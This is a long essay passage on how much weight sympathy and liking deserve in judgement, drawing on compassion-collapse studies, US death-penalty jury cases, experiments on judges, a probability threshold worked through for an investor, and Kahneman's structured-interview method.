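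Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated Cameron and Payne's Experiment 1 online with 1,177 Americans. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected to be asked how much they would donate. They also felt worse after seeing eight. Participants who said they had expected a request for money reported more compassion than the rest, whereas Cameron and Payne's account predicts less.

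The experiment may have done little to change whether people expected a request for donations. Of those who had heard nothing about donating, 59% expected one anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering children usually come with a request. Of those who had heard about it, 33% still did not expect one. Hagman and colleagues also repeated only the first of Cameron and Payne's three experiments, and one of the colleagues is Paul Slovic, whose explanation Cameron and Payne had challenged. But the new sample was almost ten times as large as the original, and compassion did not fade at all, which is a problem for both explanations.

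### What suppression may cost the person who does it

Suppressing compassion might also affect a person's own moral outlook. In *The Cost of Callousness* (2012), Cameron and Payne showed people pictures that arouse compassion and asked some to suppress it, some to suppress their distress, and others to feel whatever came. Everyone then rated how central morality was to their identity and how strongly they believed that moral rules should always be followed.

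Among people who had held back compassion, those who still saw themselves as highly moral were more willing to say that moral rules could be broken, while those who still thought the rules should always be followed saw morality as less central to their identity. Other participants showed no such trade-off. In *The cost of callousness*, Cameron and Payne explain this as dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own standards, which people can relieve by changing either the standards or their view of themselves.

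The Association for Psychological Science's *Suppressing Feelings of Compassion Makes People Feel Less Moral* put the result more strongly, saying that people "lose a bit of their commitment to morality". The experiment's result was smaller and stranger: people gave up some of one commitment or some of the other. It also measured what people said about themselves soon after looking at pictures, not how they behaved or whether the change lasted. Deciding that moral rules have exceptions is also not always a loss, and Huck would have been right to do so on the raft.

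People can discount a feeling without suppressing it. Cameron and Payne's participants tried not to feel compassion, but a donor can be moved by Rokia's photograph, admit it, and still send the money to a charity that helps more children. The investor can keep feeling sorry for the man who owes her nephew £5,000 while she works out a repayment plan he can afford. She hasn't tried to stop caring about him, so she has no need to think less of her principles or of herself.

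## How do courts treat sympathy?

Most people can choose how much weight to give their sympathy, but judges and jurors often have an official duty to set it aside. Federal judges in the United States swear to do justice "without respect to persons", which means treating litigants alike whoever they are. If the investor sued the man for the £5,000, a judge would have to ignore his lost home and his jokes in the witness box when deciding whether he owed the money.

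### The dispassionate judge

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a good judge must be able to put away "all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". Maroney (2013) finds in *The Emotionally Intelligent Judge* that American lawyers and politicians still largely agree. In 2009, President Barack Obama said he wanted a Supreme Court justice with empathy, and critics accused him of abandoning the rule of law. His nominee, Sonia Sotomayor, assured senators that judges "can't rely on what's in their heart".

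*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) gives two good reasons for judges to set sympathy aside. The same rules should apply to litigants a judge pities and litigants a judge finds repellent. A ruling on a new question also becomes a precedent, so pity for one litigant can settle the law for thousands of other people. A third reason is that people do not feel sympathy equally for everyone. *Reassessing the Judicial Empathy Debate* (Cormack, 2021) argues that Black Americans receive less empathy in court and that this contributes to their longer prison sentences.

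Justice William Brennan was one of the few judges to reject the ideal of dispassionate judging. He credited empathy for his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court ruled that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits. Defenders of judicial empathy argue that it helps judges understand lives unlike their own. Both they and their critics worry that people empathize most easily with those who resemble them, but the critics want judges to stop relying on empathy, while the defenders want judges to extend it to more people.

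Courts have traditionally trusted jurors less than judges to control their feelings, so trial judges often instruct jurors to put their feelings aside. The Supreme Court once had to decide whether a judge could give that instruction to a jury considering a death sentence. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who studied American juries in the 1960s, attributed about a fifth of the disagreements between judges and juries over criminal verdicts to the jury's sympathies.

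### "Mere" sympathy

A California jury convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a fifteen-year-old girl and sentenced him to death. At the sentencing hearing, his relatives described him as peaceful, and Brown said he was ashamed of his past crimes and asked for mercy. The judge told the jurors to weigh the aggravating circumstances, which favour a harsher sentence, against the mitigating ones, which favour a lighter one. He warned them against acting on "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling".

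The California Supreme Court reversed Albert Brown's death sentence because it thought that warning jurors not to be swayed by sympathy had denied him the right to have them consider it. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4, and upheld the instruction.

The case was difficult because the Court had already imposed two requirements on death sentences. States must guide jurors' choices so that sentences are not arbitrary, and they must let jurors consider any mitigating evidence about the defendant's character, record or crime. Warning jurors against sympathy helps meet the first requirement but may violate the second.

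Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, asked how a reasonable juror would understand the warning. He thought such a juror would apply the word "mere" to the whole list, and so take "mere sympathy" to mean sympathy unconnected with the evidence. The other items on the list, such as conjecture and prejudice, would confirm that the judge was warning against irrelevant influences. He also thought that jurors who had just heard witnesses describe Brown's good qualities would be unlikely to think they had to ignore that testimony. Rehnquist added that higher courts can review a sentence properly only if jurors base it on evidence in the record.

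Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a concurring opinion, described a death sentence as a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime. She agreed that the warning was acceptable by itself, but feared that the instructions and the lawyers' remarks together might have misled the jury. She wanted the state court to check.

Brennan argued in dissent that ordinary jurors do not analyse the word "mere" as lawyers do, and would take the judge to mean that sympathy was improper. Much mitigating evidence, such as evidence that a defendant's parents beat him, matters to jurors largely because it makes them sympathise. Jurors who thought they had to suppress their sympathy might therefore disregard the evidence too. Justice Harry Blackmun added that a jury's ability to show mercy is a valuable part of deciding on a death sentence.

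The majority and Brennan agreed that jurors are allowed to be moved by a defendant's terrible childhood. They disagreed about whether jurors who heard the warning would understand this, and neither side had good evidence about how jurors understand such instructions. The trial judge could have avoided the problem by telling jurors that they could act on sympathy if the evidence justified it.

### Where later cases drew the line

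Two years later, the Court overturned a death sentence in *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989) because the jury had no way to act on mitigating evidence. Johnny Paul Penry had an intellectual disability and had been abused as a child. Texas jurors had to answer set questions, such as whether the defendant would be dangerous in future. Penry's history might make him seem less blameworthy but also more dangerous, so a juror who thought he deserved to live could not say so by answering the questions honestly. O'Connor's opinion for the Court relied on her phrase about a reasoned moral response.

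*Saffle v. Parks* (1990) concerned an Oklahoma judge who had told jurors to avoid "any influence of sympathy", without the word "mere". The Court let the death sentence stand, again by five votes to four, partly because a prisoner whose ordinary appeals are over usually cannot benefit from a new constitutional rule. Justice Anthony Kennedy also argued that a state must let jurors consider mitigating facts but may control how they consider them. He did not want a defendant's life to depend on whether the defendant happened to touch a particular juror's feelings.

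Under these rulings, states must allow jurors to consider the facts that arouse sympathy, but they may tell jurors not to treat the sympathy itself as a reason. Kennedy's worry is reasonable, since two defendants with equally terrible childhoods should not receive different sentences because one of them cries more convincingly. But the law lets a terrible childhood count in a defendant's favor without specifying how much weight it should have against a murder, so jurors may have no way to judge that weight except by how strongly the childhood moves them.

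California has since allowed more room for sympathy than the Constitution requires. Its standard jury instructions for death penalty cases now list sympathy or compassion for the defendant as a mitigating circumstance. Sympathy for the defendant's family does not count, so a mother's grief at her son's possible execution is relevant only if it reveals something good about his character or background, such as that he looked after her.

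### Judges and the people in front of them

The Supreme Court was concerned with jurors, and judges generally claim they can set their own feelings aside. Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, tested this claim with two law professors, Rachlinski and Guthrie. Between 2008 and 2013, they gave short written cases to about 1,800 judges, mostly American, at 18 training events. The versions of each case posed the same legal question but involved a more or less appealing person. Each judge read one version and answered anonymously.

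The table shows how often judges ruled in that person's favour in five of the cases.

| Legal question | More sympathetic person | Less sympathetic person | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it forgery of an identification card to paste a fake visa into a real passport? | Father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant: 56% | Killer hired by a drug cartel: 40% | 16 |
| Does a doctor's statement obtained after an arrest count as a defence for possessing medical marijuana? | Man of 55 dying of bone cancer: 84% | Man of 19 with mild seizures, on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend: 54% | 30 |
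| May a jail strip-search everyone it admits? | Student arrested at a protest: 84% | Armed robber: 50% | 34 |
| Should a court cancel credit card debt that the debtor could not afford? | Debtor who visited a sick mother: 52% | Debtor who went on a spring-break holiday: 32% | 20 |
| Could a ferry terminal make its janitor take a random drug test? | Janitor with marijuana: 56% | Janitor with heroin: 45% | 11 |

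In the sixth case, a businessman had secretly dumped poison in a lake. Judges typically ordered him to pay $1 million in punitive damages if he came from their own state and $1.5 million if he came from another. The difference was due to favouritism towards locals rather than sympathy, since his conduct made him unappealing.

The visa case is the clearest example. Both men did exactly the same thing, so the statute either covered both or neither. Federal judges could legitimately be kinder to the father at sentencing, when they may consider a defendant's motives. On average, they gave him about two and a half months less than the killer, regardless of how they had interpreted the law. They could have limited their sympathy to sentencing, but Wistrich and colleagues found that it also affected how they interpreted the law.

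Even so, a gap of 16 points means most judges would probably have made the same ruling for either man. The researchers also chose questions that the law left open, and contrasted people as different as a desperate father and a hired killer. Feelings probably have less influence in the many cases where the law is clear. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, thought it would be inhumane to ignore the merits when two results are almost equally defensible. That may be right for the father, but if a judge reads the statute narrowly to help him, the same reading would apply to the next killer.

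Some results are weaker than they look in the table. Chance would produce a gap like the one in the drug-testing case about 8% of the time, although the gap was slightly larger among the three groups of judges who read that the janitor had more heroin and a list of contacts at a high school. In an early version of the strip-search case, 60 appeal judges read about either a nun arrested at an anti-war protest or a robber. They ruled for the nun 48% of the time and for the robber 63% of the time, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, but only 36 such judges took part.

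Sympathy is the researchers' explanation for the judges' decisions, but they did not measure it or ask the judges what they felt. They concede that a debtor who looks after a sick mother may seem less likely to have planned a fraud, which would be a relevant difference. They also note that releasing a heroin dealer harms society more than releasing a marijuana smoker. The judges were not supposed to consider that harm, but a judge who did would be making a practical calculation rather than failing to discount sympathy.

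### Liking and emotion

Maroney's *Why Choose?* (2015) welcomed the experiments but argued that they tested the affect heuristic, not emotion. A one-page description of a cartel killer produces a quick sense that he is bad. An emotion such as compassion or righteous anger usually also involves a judgement about what has happened, and the person who feels it can often explain it. It may develop over weeks of hearing evidence. In Maroney's view, feeling, like thinking, can be fast or slow, and the experiments covered only fast feelings.

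Maroney asks readers to imagine a judge sentencing a drug addict who stole an elderly widow's home to pay for drugs. The addict sincerely wants treatment, and his children will go into poor foster care if he is imprisoned. The widow has wept in court. A conscientious judge will feel several conflicting emotions, each for a reason, and cannot reduce them to liking or disliking. Maroney also objects to the choice between "heart" and "head" in the article's title. The researchers describe judges as bending the law to reach a just result, but they deliberately chose cases with no clear law to bend.

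This criticism limits what the experiments prove about judges, but it is a weaker defense of warm feelings in general. An employer or investor may want to discount their liking for an appealing person, and the experiments suggest that professional training doesn't remove the influence of such feelings. Maroney accepts this, and says judges should notice and question their likes and dislikes. Her evidence that slower emotions improve judgment consists mostly of judges' own accounts and examples of eloquent rulings. Nobody has shown that judges with slower emotions treat the father and the killer more alike.

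Maroney also argues that denying emotion makes judges worse at managing it. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Judge*, she quotes a California judge who described himself as "kind of like an iceberg". Psychological research suggests that trying not to feel an emotion rarely weakens it. The effort raises the heart rate, impairs memory and reasoning, and can make unwanted thoughts return more often. People who also deny that they are upset may blame their agitation on someone who did not cause it.

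Judges describe this strain. An Australian magistrate said that judges either become terribly upset or grow a skin "as thick as a rhino", and thought that the second kind could no longer do the job. Maroney also describes a Florida judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed for abusing litigants and lawyers. His psychiatrist testified that he over-controlled his emotions and could not fit them into his life. But this is one case, which Maroney chose because the judge failed, and most of the laboratory research did not involve judges. The evidence supports her warning about suppression better than it supports any claim about how often suppression leads to bad rulings.

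Maroney recommends reappraisal, which means examining the thoughts behind an emotion and changing any that are mistaken. A Los Angeles judge listed what made him angry in court and decided that a lawyer's incompetence deserved anger but things like lateness and ringing phones did not, since he was sometimes late himself. A judge could use the same method to ask whether compassion for a defendant came from the defendant's illness or from his resemblance to the judge's own son.

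### Telling jurors to set feelings aside

Jurors have less practice than judges at examining their feelings, and researchers know little about what jurors do when a judge tells them to ignore a feeling. Maroney (2016), in *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges*, reports that feelings can influence mock jurors even when they know the feelings are irrelevant to the case. The effects of emotion on judgements of legal responsibility are probably modest to moderate. Real jurors may be influenced less than mock jurors because they hear days of dull evidence and deliberate together, or more because they see real suffering.

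Instructions to disregard emotional information can also backfire. In a 1997 experiment, Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan gave mock jurors emotional information about a defendant's criminal past. Jurors told to disregard it judged him more harshly than those free to use it. The instruction may have drawn attention to the information, or the effort of ignoring it may have kept it in mind.

Asking people to explain their decisions has worked better. Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock (1998) made some people angry with a film clip, then asked them to judge unrelated cases in which negligence had injured someone. The angry participants blamed the defendants more. The effect was weaker among those who expected to justify their judgements to someone afterwards. They were just as angry, so they seem to have given the anger less weight. Anger at a film is easy to discount, however, because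 it plainly has nothing to do with the defendant.

A feeling about the defendant is harder to set aside, because it can affect how jurors see the evidence. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which people had to decide whether a message on an internet bulletin board was legally more like a newspaper article or a telephone call. Their answers tended to favour the person suing if he was likeable and go against him if he was odious. They then applied the same view of the legal question to an unrelated case.

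*Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three mock civil trials. Jurors who felt more negatively about a defendant agreed more with the evidence against that defendant, even evidence unrelated to the defendant's behaviour. They were also more likely to find the defendant liable, and they believed they had decided impartially. These results are correlations, so strong evidence may have caused some of the dislike. But they suggest that many jurors could promise in good faith to ignore their feelings and then fail.

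### Banning a feeling or checking its cause

A judge who bans sympathy may be asking jurors to do the impossible, and risks making them ignore facts that the law wants them to consider. The legal scholar Teneille Brown adds in *The Affective Blindness of Evidence Law* (2011) that the ideal juror would then resemble a psychopath, who can reason without remorse or empathy. That comparison is unfair to the Supreme Court's majority, which allowed jurors to respond to the evidence about a defendant's life, but it is a fairer criticism of the Oklahoma instruction, which told jurors to avoid any influence of sympathy.

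Courts can instead ask jurors which fact prompts their sympathy, and whether that fact matters to the question they must answer. The father's sick daughter is relevant to his sentence but not to the meaning of "forging". California's rule about a defendant's family works this way, directing jurors to consider what a mother's tears reveal about her son rather than the tears themselves.

Wistrich and colleagues found some evidence that sympathy sways judges less when a case concerns a group instead of one person. In the strip-search case, they told some judges that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of a group. Support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the robber stayed at about 50%. The gap shrank from 34 points to 14, although nobody had told the judges to control their sympathy. The researchers suggest that the group lawsuit reminded judges of the other people the jail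 would search, most of whom were less like the student. The evidence that the gap shrank is only suggestive, because chance would produce such a change about 7% of the time.

Checking the cause of a feeling can miss bias, because people can usually find a relevant fact to justify a liking. A juror may be moved by one defendant's hard childhood and hardly notice the same childhood in a defendant of another race. That sympathy would pass the check because it responds to a real hardship. The juror also has to ask whether the same hardship would count as much in someone less appealing. A complete ban on sympathy would treat the two defendants equally if jurors could obey it, but only by ignoring both childhoods.

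According to Maroney, researchers do not yet know which instructions help jurors use their feelings properly. Courts can already reduce the problem by separating decisions where hardship is relevant from those where it is not. If the investor sued in England, the judge would first decide whether the man owed her the £5,000, regardless of his lost home. The court could then consider what he could afford when deciding how quickly he had to pay.

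## Should feelings count for less when the stakes are higher?

Courts require more proof to convict someone of a crime than to order them to repay a debt, because a wrongful conviction does more harm. But they don't assume that witnesses are less reliable in criminal trials. Similarly, how strongly a feeling supports a belief is separate from how sure someone needs to be before acting on that belief.

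### How sure is sure enough?

Return to the investor before she has handed over any money. Suppose, with invented figures, that if her acquaintance is honest, investing her £60,000 will leave her £6,000 better off than keeping it in the bank. If he is dishonest, she will lose £54,000. Write *G* for the gain, *L* for the loss and *p* for the chance that he is honest. Investing pays on average if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

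which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

She has nine times as much to lose as to gain, so *L* is 9, *G* is 1 and the threshold is 90%. At exactly 90%, nine gains of £6,000 would balance one loss of £54,000.

This treats every pound alike. If losing a pound would hurt her twice as much as gaining one would please her, *L* would be 18 and the threshold about 95%.

Suppose his accounts and references make her 85% sure he is honest, and her liking for him still has a likelihood ratio of 2.

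| What she does with her liking | Ratio she uses | Her estimate that he is honest | Does it pass 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs it correctly | 2 | 92% | Yes |
| Gives it no weight | 1 | 85% | No |
| Counts it against him | ½ | 74% | No |

Her liking changes the decision. At 92%, investing is worth about £1,100 to her on average, and she would give that up by ignoring the feeling.

Higher stakes raise the threshold if the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain. If both became ten times larger, the threshold would still be 90%. The ratio of 2 stays the same in either case, because the size of the investment doesn't change how often she warms to honest and dishonest people. If she lowers the ratio because she has so much to lose, she counts the possible loss twice, in the threshold and in the evidence.

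A warm feeling does change fewer decisions when the threshold is high. With a ratio of 2, her liking can change the decision only if she is between 82% and 90% sure from the other evidence. If she could lose only as much as she could gain, the threshold would be 50%, and her liking could change the decision if the other evidence left her between 33% and 50% sure. This may be why people feel that liking someone is enough reason to lend them an umbrella but not their savings.

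A lack of warmth can also change a serious decision. Suppose the accounts and references had made her 95% sure, but she felt no warmth towards him. On the earlier figures, a lack of warmth has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers her estimate to 86%, so she should keep her money.

Higher stakes also make it worth paying for more evidence. At 92%, she still has an 8% chance of losing £54,000. A check that was certain to expose a dishonest partner would save her about £4,400 on average. If all the sums were a hundred times smaller, the same check would save her £44. She should therefore pay an accountant £500 for such a check in the first case but not the second. A real check would be worth less because it would miss some dishonest partners.

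She might object that she doesn't know that the ratio is 2. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she warms to 80% of honest partners and 40% of dishonest ones, or to 60% of both. She would then expect to warm to 70% of honest partners and 50% of dishonest ones, a ratio of 1.4. Her estimate would be 89%, so she should not invest. Doubt about a feeling is a good reason to give it less weight, whether she is deciding to make this investment or to lend £20.

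Higher stakes would weaken the feeling as evidence only if they made her liking for someone a less reliable sign of that person's honesty, or made her worse at judging how reliable a sign it was.

### Bigger prizes for deceivers

A dishonest man has more reason to be charming when he could take £54,000 than when he could take £20. If extra effort to charm her raised the share of dishonest partners she warms to from 40% to 70%, while she still warmed to 80% of honest ones, the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.1. Her estimate would then be 87%, below the threshold.

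Honest people also try to be likeable when they need an investor. If honest and dishonest partners both succeeded with nearly everyone, the ratio would approach 1, and an investor would learn almost nothing from liking one of them. Similarly, a moving story is almost no evidence about a charity that has a thousand patients to choose from.

This is a sound argument for discounting some warm feelings more as the stakes rise, but it applies only when someone knows they could gain by producing the feeling. If the investor had liked the man for years before he learned of her savings, his interest in them could not explain why she liked him. An unconscious patient cannot be performing to win a doctor's sympathy, however grave the decision.

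Large sums may also attract more swindlers. That is a reason for her to start with a lower estimate of the chance that he is honest, before she considers how she feels, but it doesn't make her liking for him a weaker sign of his honesty.

### Hope, fear and probability

Serious decisions also tend to arouse stronger feelings, which may make people pay less attention to probabilities. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* by asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When people imagined they were certain to get their choice, 35% preferred the kiss. When they imagined a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. The researchers concluded that a small chance of something exciting attracts people more than the same chance of something dull.

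Another of their experiments used unpleasant outcomes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports the typical amounts that people said they would pay to avoid them:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance of it | 99% chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain fine as to avoid an unlikely one, but the likelihood of an electric shock made little difference to what they would pay to avoid it. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. He argues that people who feel strongly about an outcome think about how bad it would be and not about how likely it is. He is writing about fear, but he believes hope has the same effect, which would help explain why people buy lottery tickets. If he is right, an investor picturing her own name on a delivery van may not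 care whether the man is 85% or 92% likely to be honest, although her decision depends on it.

The kiss result has since failed to replicate. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) put the same choice to 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 published findings. When the prize was unlikely, 47% preferred the kiss, and when it was certain, 51% did, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The kiss result matters more here than the shock result because the kiss is the pleasant outcome. They did not repeat the shock experiment.

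Sunstein's own experiment gives the idea only weak support. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others, and some read a plain description of the cancer while others read a gruesome one. The higher risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 (173%) with the plain description and from $133 to $241 (81%) with the gruesome one. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, and in dollars they were almost the same, at $123 and $108.

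A tenfold increase in risk should have raised payments about tenfold, so even the students who read the plain description responded too little. Other studies that Sunstein cites suggest that people are poor at distinguishing small probabilities whether or not they feel strongly. In one, people offered to pay the same average insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. The investor faces much larger probabilities, so this weakness may matter less to her.

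Feelings may also be insensitive to probability without spoiling the decision. Sunstein describes a study in which people said how much they would pay for risky investments. The chance of losing money affected the prices they offered but hardly affected how worried they felt. They seem to have set their worry aside when naming a price.

Hsee and Rottenstreich argue in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) that feelings also respond weakly to amounts. The investor might therefore dread losing £6,000 almost as much as losing £60,000. She should work out *L* and *G* on paper, because the strength of her dread is a poor measure of either.

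None of this makes her liking a weaker sign that the man is honest. Probability neglect is a mistake in using an estimate, and she can make it however she reached the estimate. Writing down the threshold before she pictures the business would be a better precaution than lowering the ratio. Sunstein also expects people to neglect probability less when they can see what they lose by it, and people with a great deal at stake may be more likely to notice that loss.

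### Rare decisions

People rarely get enough practice at their largest decisions to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a hunch. The investor may have learned from small loans whom she can trust with £20. But a dishonest person may repay £20 to protect a friendship, so she learned little from those loans about whom to trust with £60,000.

This gives her good reason to doubt that the ratio is as high as 2, but because she is inexperienced, not because the sum is large. A fire commander decides whether to send people into burning buildings, and often learns within minutes whether the decision was right. Someone choosing a carpet for the second time in their life has little at stake and almost no practice. The commander's hunches deserve more weight than the carpet buyer's, even though far more depends on them.

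### Asking why, and waiting

If high stakes justify more care, the investor needs to know which precautions work. The simplest is to ask what caused her warm feeling. In principle, this removes a bias without pushing her judgements in one direction. She might trace some of her warmth to the terrace and give that part less weight. Or she might realise that she warmed to the man when he admitted that an earlier business had failed, which is some evidence of honesty.

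However, the main experimental support for the method is the 1983 work on mood, in which reminding people of the cause of their mood changed their answers only when the mood was bad. The method therefore has almost no direct support for warm feelings. It also fails if people identify the wrong cause.

Waiting should help with feelings that pass quickly. If the investor decides a week after lunch, the effects of the wine and sunshine will have worn off, whether they made the man seem better or worse. But a delay won't remove a liking that has already lasted for weeks. It may also favour refusal, since an offer can lapse while someone thinks about it.

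People may also use the extra time to talk themselves into what they already wanted. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* (Carpenter, Yates and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of this happening before a choice, in which a graduate compares two jobs. One has a private office and a short commute, while the other pays $1,400 more and has better holidays. The graduate leans slightly towards the first, scoring it +2 against −2 for the second, but then begins to think that offices matter more, pay matters less, and the lower salary isn't so bad. The scores become +18 and −23, although neither job has changed.

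The figures are invented, but Carpenter and colleagues cite several experiments showing that people do change their ratings in this way, which psychologists call coherence shifting. Their own studies suggest that people do this because they find it unpleasant to choose between options that are each better in some respects. Those who shifted their ratings showed less bodily arousal and found the decision easier. If so, the investor's growing ease about the man may partly be relief at no longer having to weigh him up.

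### Taking a distant view

Maroney recommends reappraisal to judges. Another form of reappraisal is distancing, in which a person imagines that the situation is far away, happened long ago or concerns someone else.

Mayiwar and Björklund (2021), in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, tested distancing in three studies with 1,483 people. In the first, people reported how prone they were to worry and how often they took a long view of bad events. They then made choices such as whether a company that needed to lay off 6,000 workers should save 2,000 jobs for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 6,000. People more prone to worry preferred safer options if they seldom took a long view, but riskier options if they often did.

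In the second study, some participants imagined the decisions as close to them and others imagined them as distant, and the same pattern appeared for fear. In the third, people thought about something in their own lives that frightened or angered them, either from up close or from a distance. Neither the emotion nor the distancing affected how much risk they took. The distanced group did estimate risks more optimistically, apparently because they felt less afraid, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

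The reversal in the first two studies is a reason for caution, because distancing didn't simply remove the influence of fear. If it had, fearful people who took a distant view would have chosen like everyone else, but they took more risks. The studies also can't show that anyone chose better. Both plans for the company save 2,000 jobs on average, so neither is a mistake for someone who cares only about the average. Mayiwar and Björklund say they cannot tell whether taking more risks is good or bad.

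Other research they describe has the same difficulty. In one study, people who tried to think like a professional trader were less aroused and took more risks. In another, people who habitually reappraised their emotions also took more risks, but responded less to changes in the probabilities and the size of possible losses. An investor with that habit might be calm and still overlook the figures that should determine the decision.

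A 2026 review of research on emotion and decisions, *Towards an Integrative Framework of Self-Regulation* by Colombi, Fusi and colleagues, also reports that reappraisal makes people take more risks, whereas hiding an emotion generally doesn't change how much risk they take. Reappraisal can make people more willing to accept unfair offers in a game where refusing means getting nothing. Someone who needs the money may benefit from accepting. But if the man proposed to keep 90% of the profits from the investor's money, her annoyance would be worth taking into account.

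The best evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which researchers could identify a mistake. Mayiwar and Björklund cite a study by Raue and colleagues in which students, doctors and hotel managers were less affected by whether the same options were described as gains or losses when the decisions were distant in time or place, or concerned other people. This was an improvement whichever option they preferred, because the description shouldn't matter. In a study by Heilman and colleagues, people who reappraised a frightening or disgusting film were less influenced by it in two later gambling games. That was also an improvement, since the film had nothing to do with the games.

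Nearly all this research concerns fear, anger and disgust, and warmth may work differently. In experiments with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki and colleagues found that the better people felt, the more risks they took. If feelings caused that difference, distancing might make a frightened investor bolder and a charmed one more cautious. But the link is only a correlation, and reminding people of good or bad experiences had no consistent effect on their attitudes to risk. An investor who is both charmed and frightened can't predict which way distancing would move her. Asking what she would advise a friend to do may still help, but she should check the answer against the 90% threshold.

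### Six scores, then a hunch

The remaining method lets people keep the feeling but controls when they consult it. Kahneman developed a version of it in the Israeli army and described it in a conversation with the writer Annie Duke, *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. In 1955 he was a young lieutenant in the army's psychology branch, which had no trained psychologists. His superior, a chemist, asked him to design a new interview for combat recruits. Until then, interviewers had talked to each recruit and scored him on their impression of how good a soldier he would be. Those scores predicted performance poorly.

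Kahneman had just read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl that compared experts' judgements with statistical predictions, and it had left him suspicious of intuition. He chose six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride". For each trait, the interviewers had to ask factual questions and give a score before moving on to the next. They were not to judge the recruit as a whole.

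The interviewers, whom the army had chosen for their intelligence, were furious. One told him, "You are turning us into robots." Kahneman offered a compromise in which they would complete the six scores his way and could then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

A few months later, the army compared the scores with the recruits' performance. The new interview predicted performance much better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the judgement interviewers made with their eyes closed was as accurate as the average of the six scores. It also contained information the scores had missed, so the army combined the two.

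The same interviewers relied on intuition before and after the change, but its value depended on when they used it. Kahneman explained to Duke that interviewers who start with an impression form it quickly and spend the rest of the conversation justifying it. Interviewers who have to score six traits first have collected a lot of separate information by the time they form an impression.

Kahneman told this story decades later and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, report that dozens of later studies found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones. They propose using the same approach for decisions such as buying a company, and call it the mediating assessments protocol. It has three rules:

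- Decide in advance which few factors matter most.
- Rate each factor on the facts, without letting the other ratings or other people's opinions influence it.
- Discuss the decision as a whole only after rating every factor, unless something such as fraud has already ruled it out.

Suppose a board is considering whether to buy a competitor. Staff write a chapter on each factor and end it by rating how strongly its evidence favours the purchase. The directors discuss the ratings one at a time, without general remarks about the deal. Once all the ratings are on display, they debate the purchase and vote. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against calculating the answer from fixed weights, because executives reject such formulas and experienced people may notice how the factors affect one another.

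The article also describes a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol. Its staff had tended to think better of a company's managers after seeing an impressive product, and now they rate the two separately. They also compare each founder with founders they already know, which gives words like "strong" a more definite meaning. Members of the firm said the process saved time and led to better decisions on several investments. But these are impressions from people who chose the method, and the article notes that measuring its effects will take years. The evidence from hiring is better, because employers can see how hundreds of recruits turn out, whereas a board may buy only one competitor.

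Scoring first can stop an early liking from raising the other ratings or an early dislike from lowering them, whereas distancing has a built-in direction. Nobody has to guess how large the bias was. The method also keeps the information in the feeling, because the overall impression still counts at the end.

Rating each factor separately works best before the feeling has formed, and the investor has already had four lunches with the man. If she now rates his bookkeeping, his treatment of past partners, the contract and the demand for catering, her liking for him may raise all four ratings. She can reduce the problem by writing down beforehand what would count as a good or bad answer on each factor, and by asking different people to rate different factors. The person who calls his former partners doesn't need to have met him or to know what the accountant thought.

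Once she has all the ratings, she can close her eyes and ask herself whether she trusts him. Her impression will depend partly on the ratings, so if they have already brought her to 85%, she should not multiply the odds by the full ratio of 2 for her trust. If she still feels uneasy about a man with excellent ratings, she should find out why before she signs. It is worth spending a few more weeks on this when she could lose £54,000.
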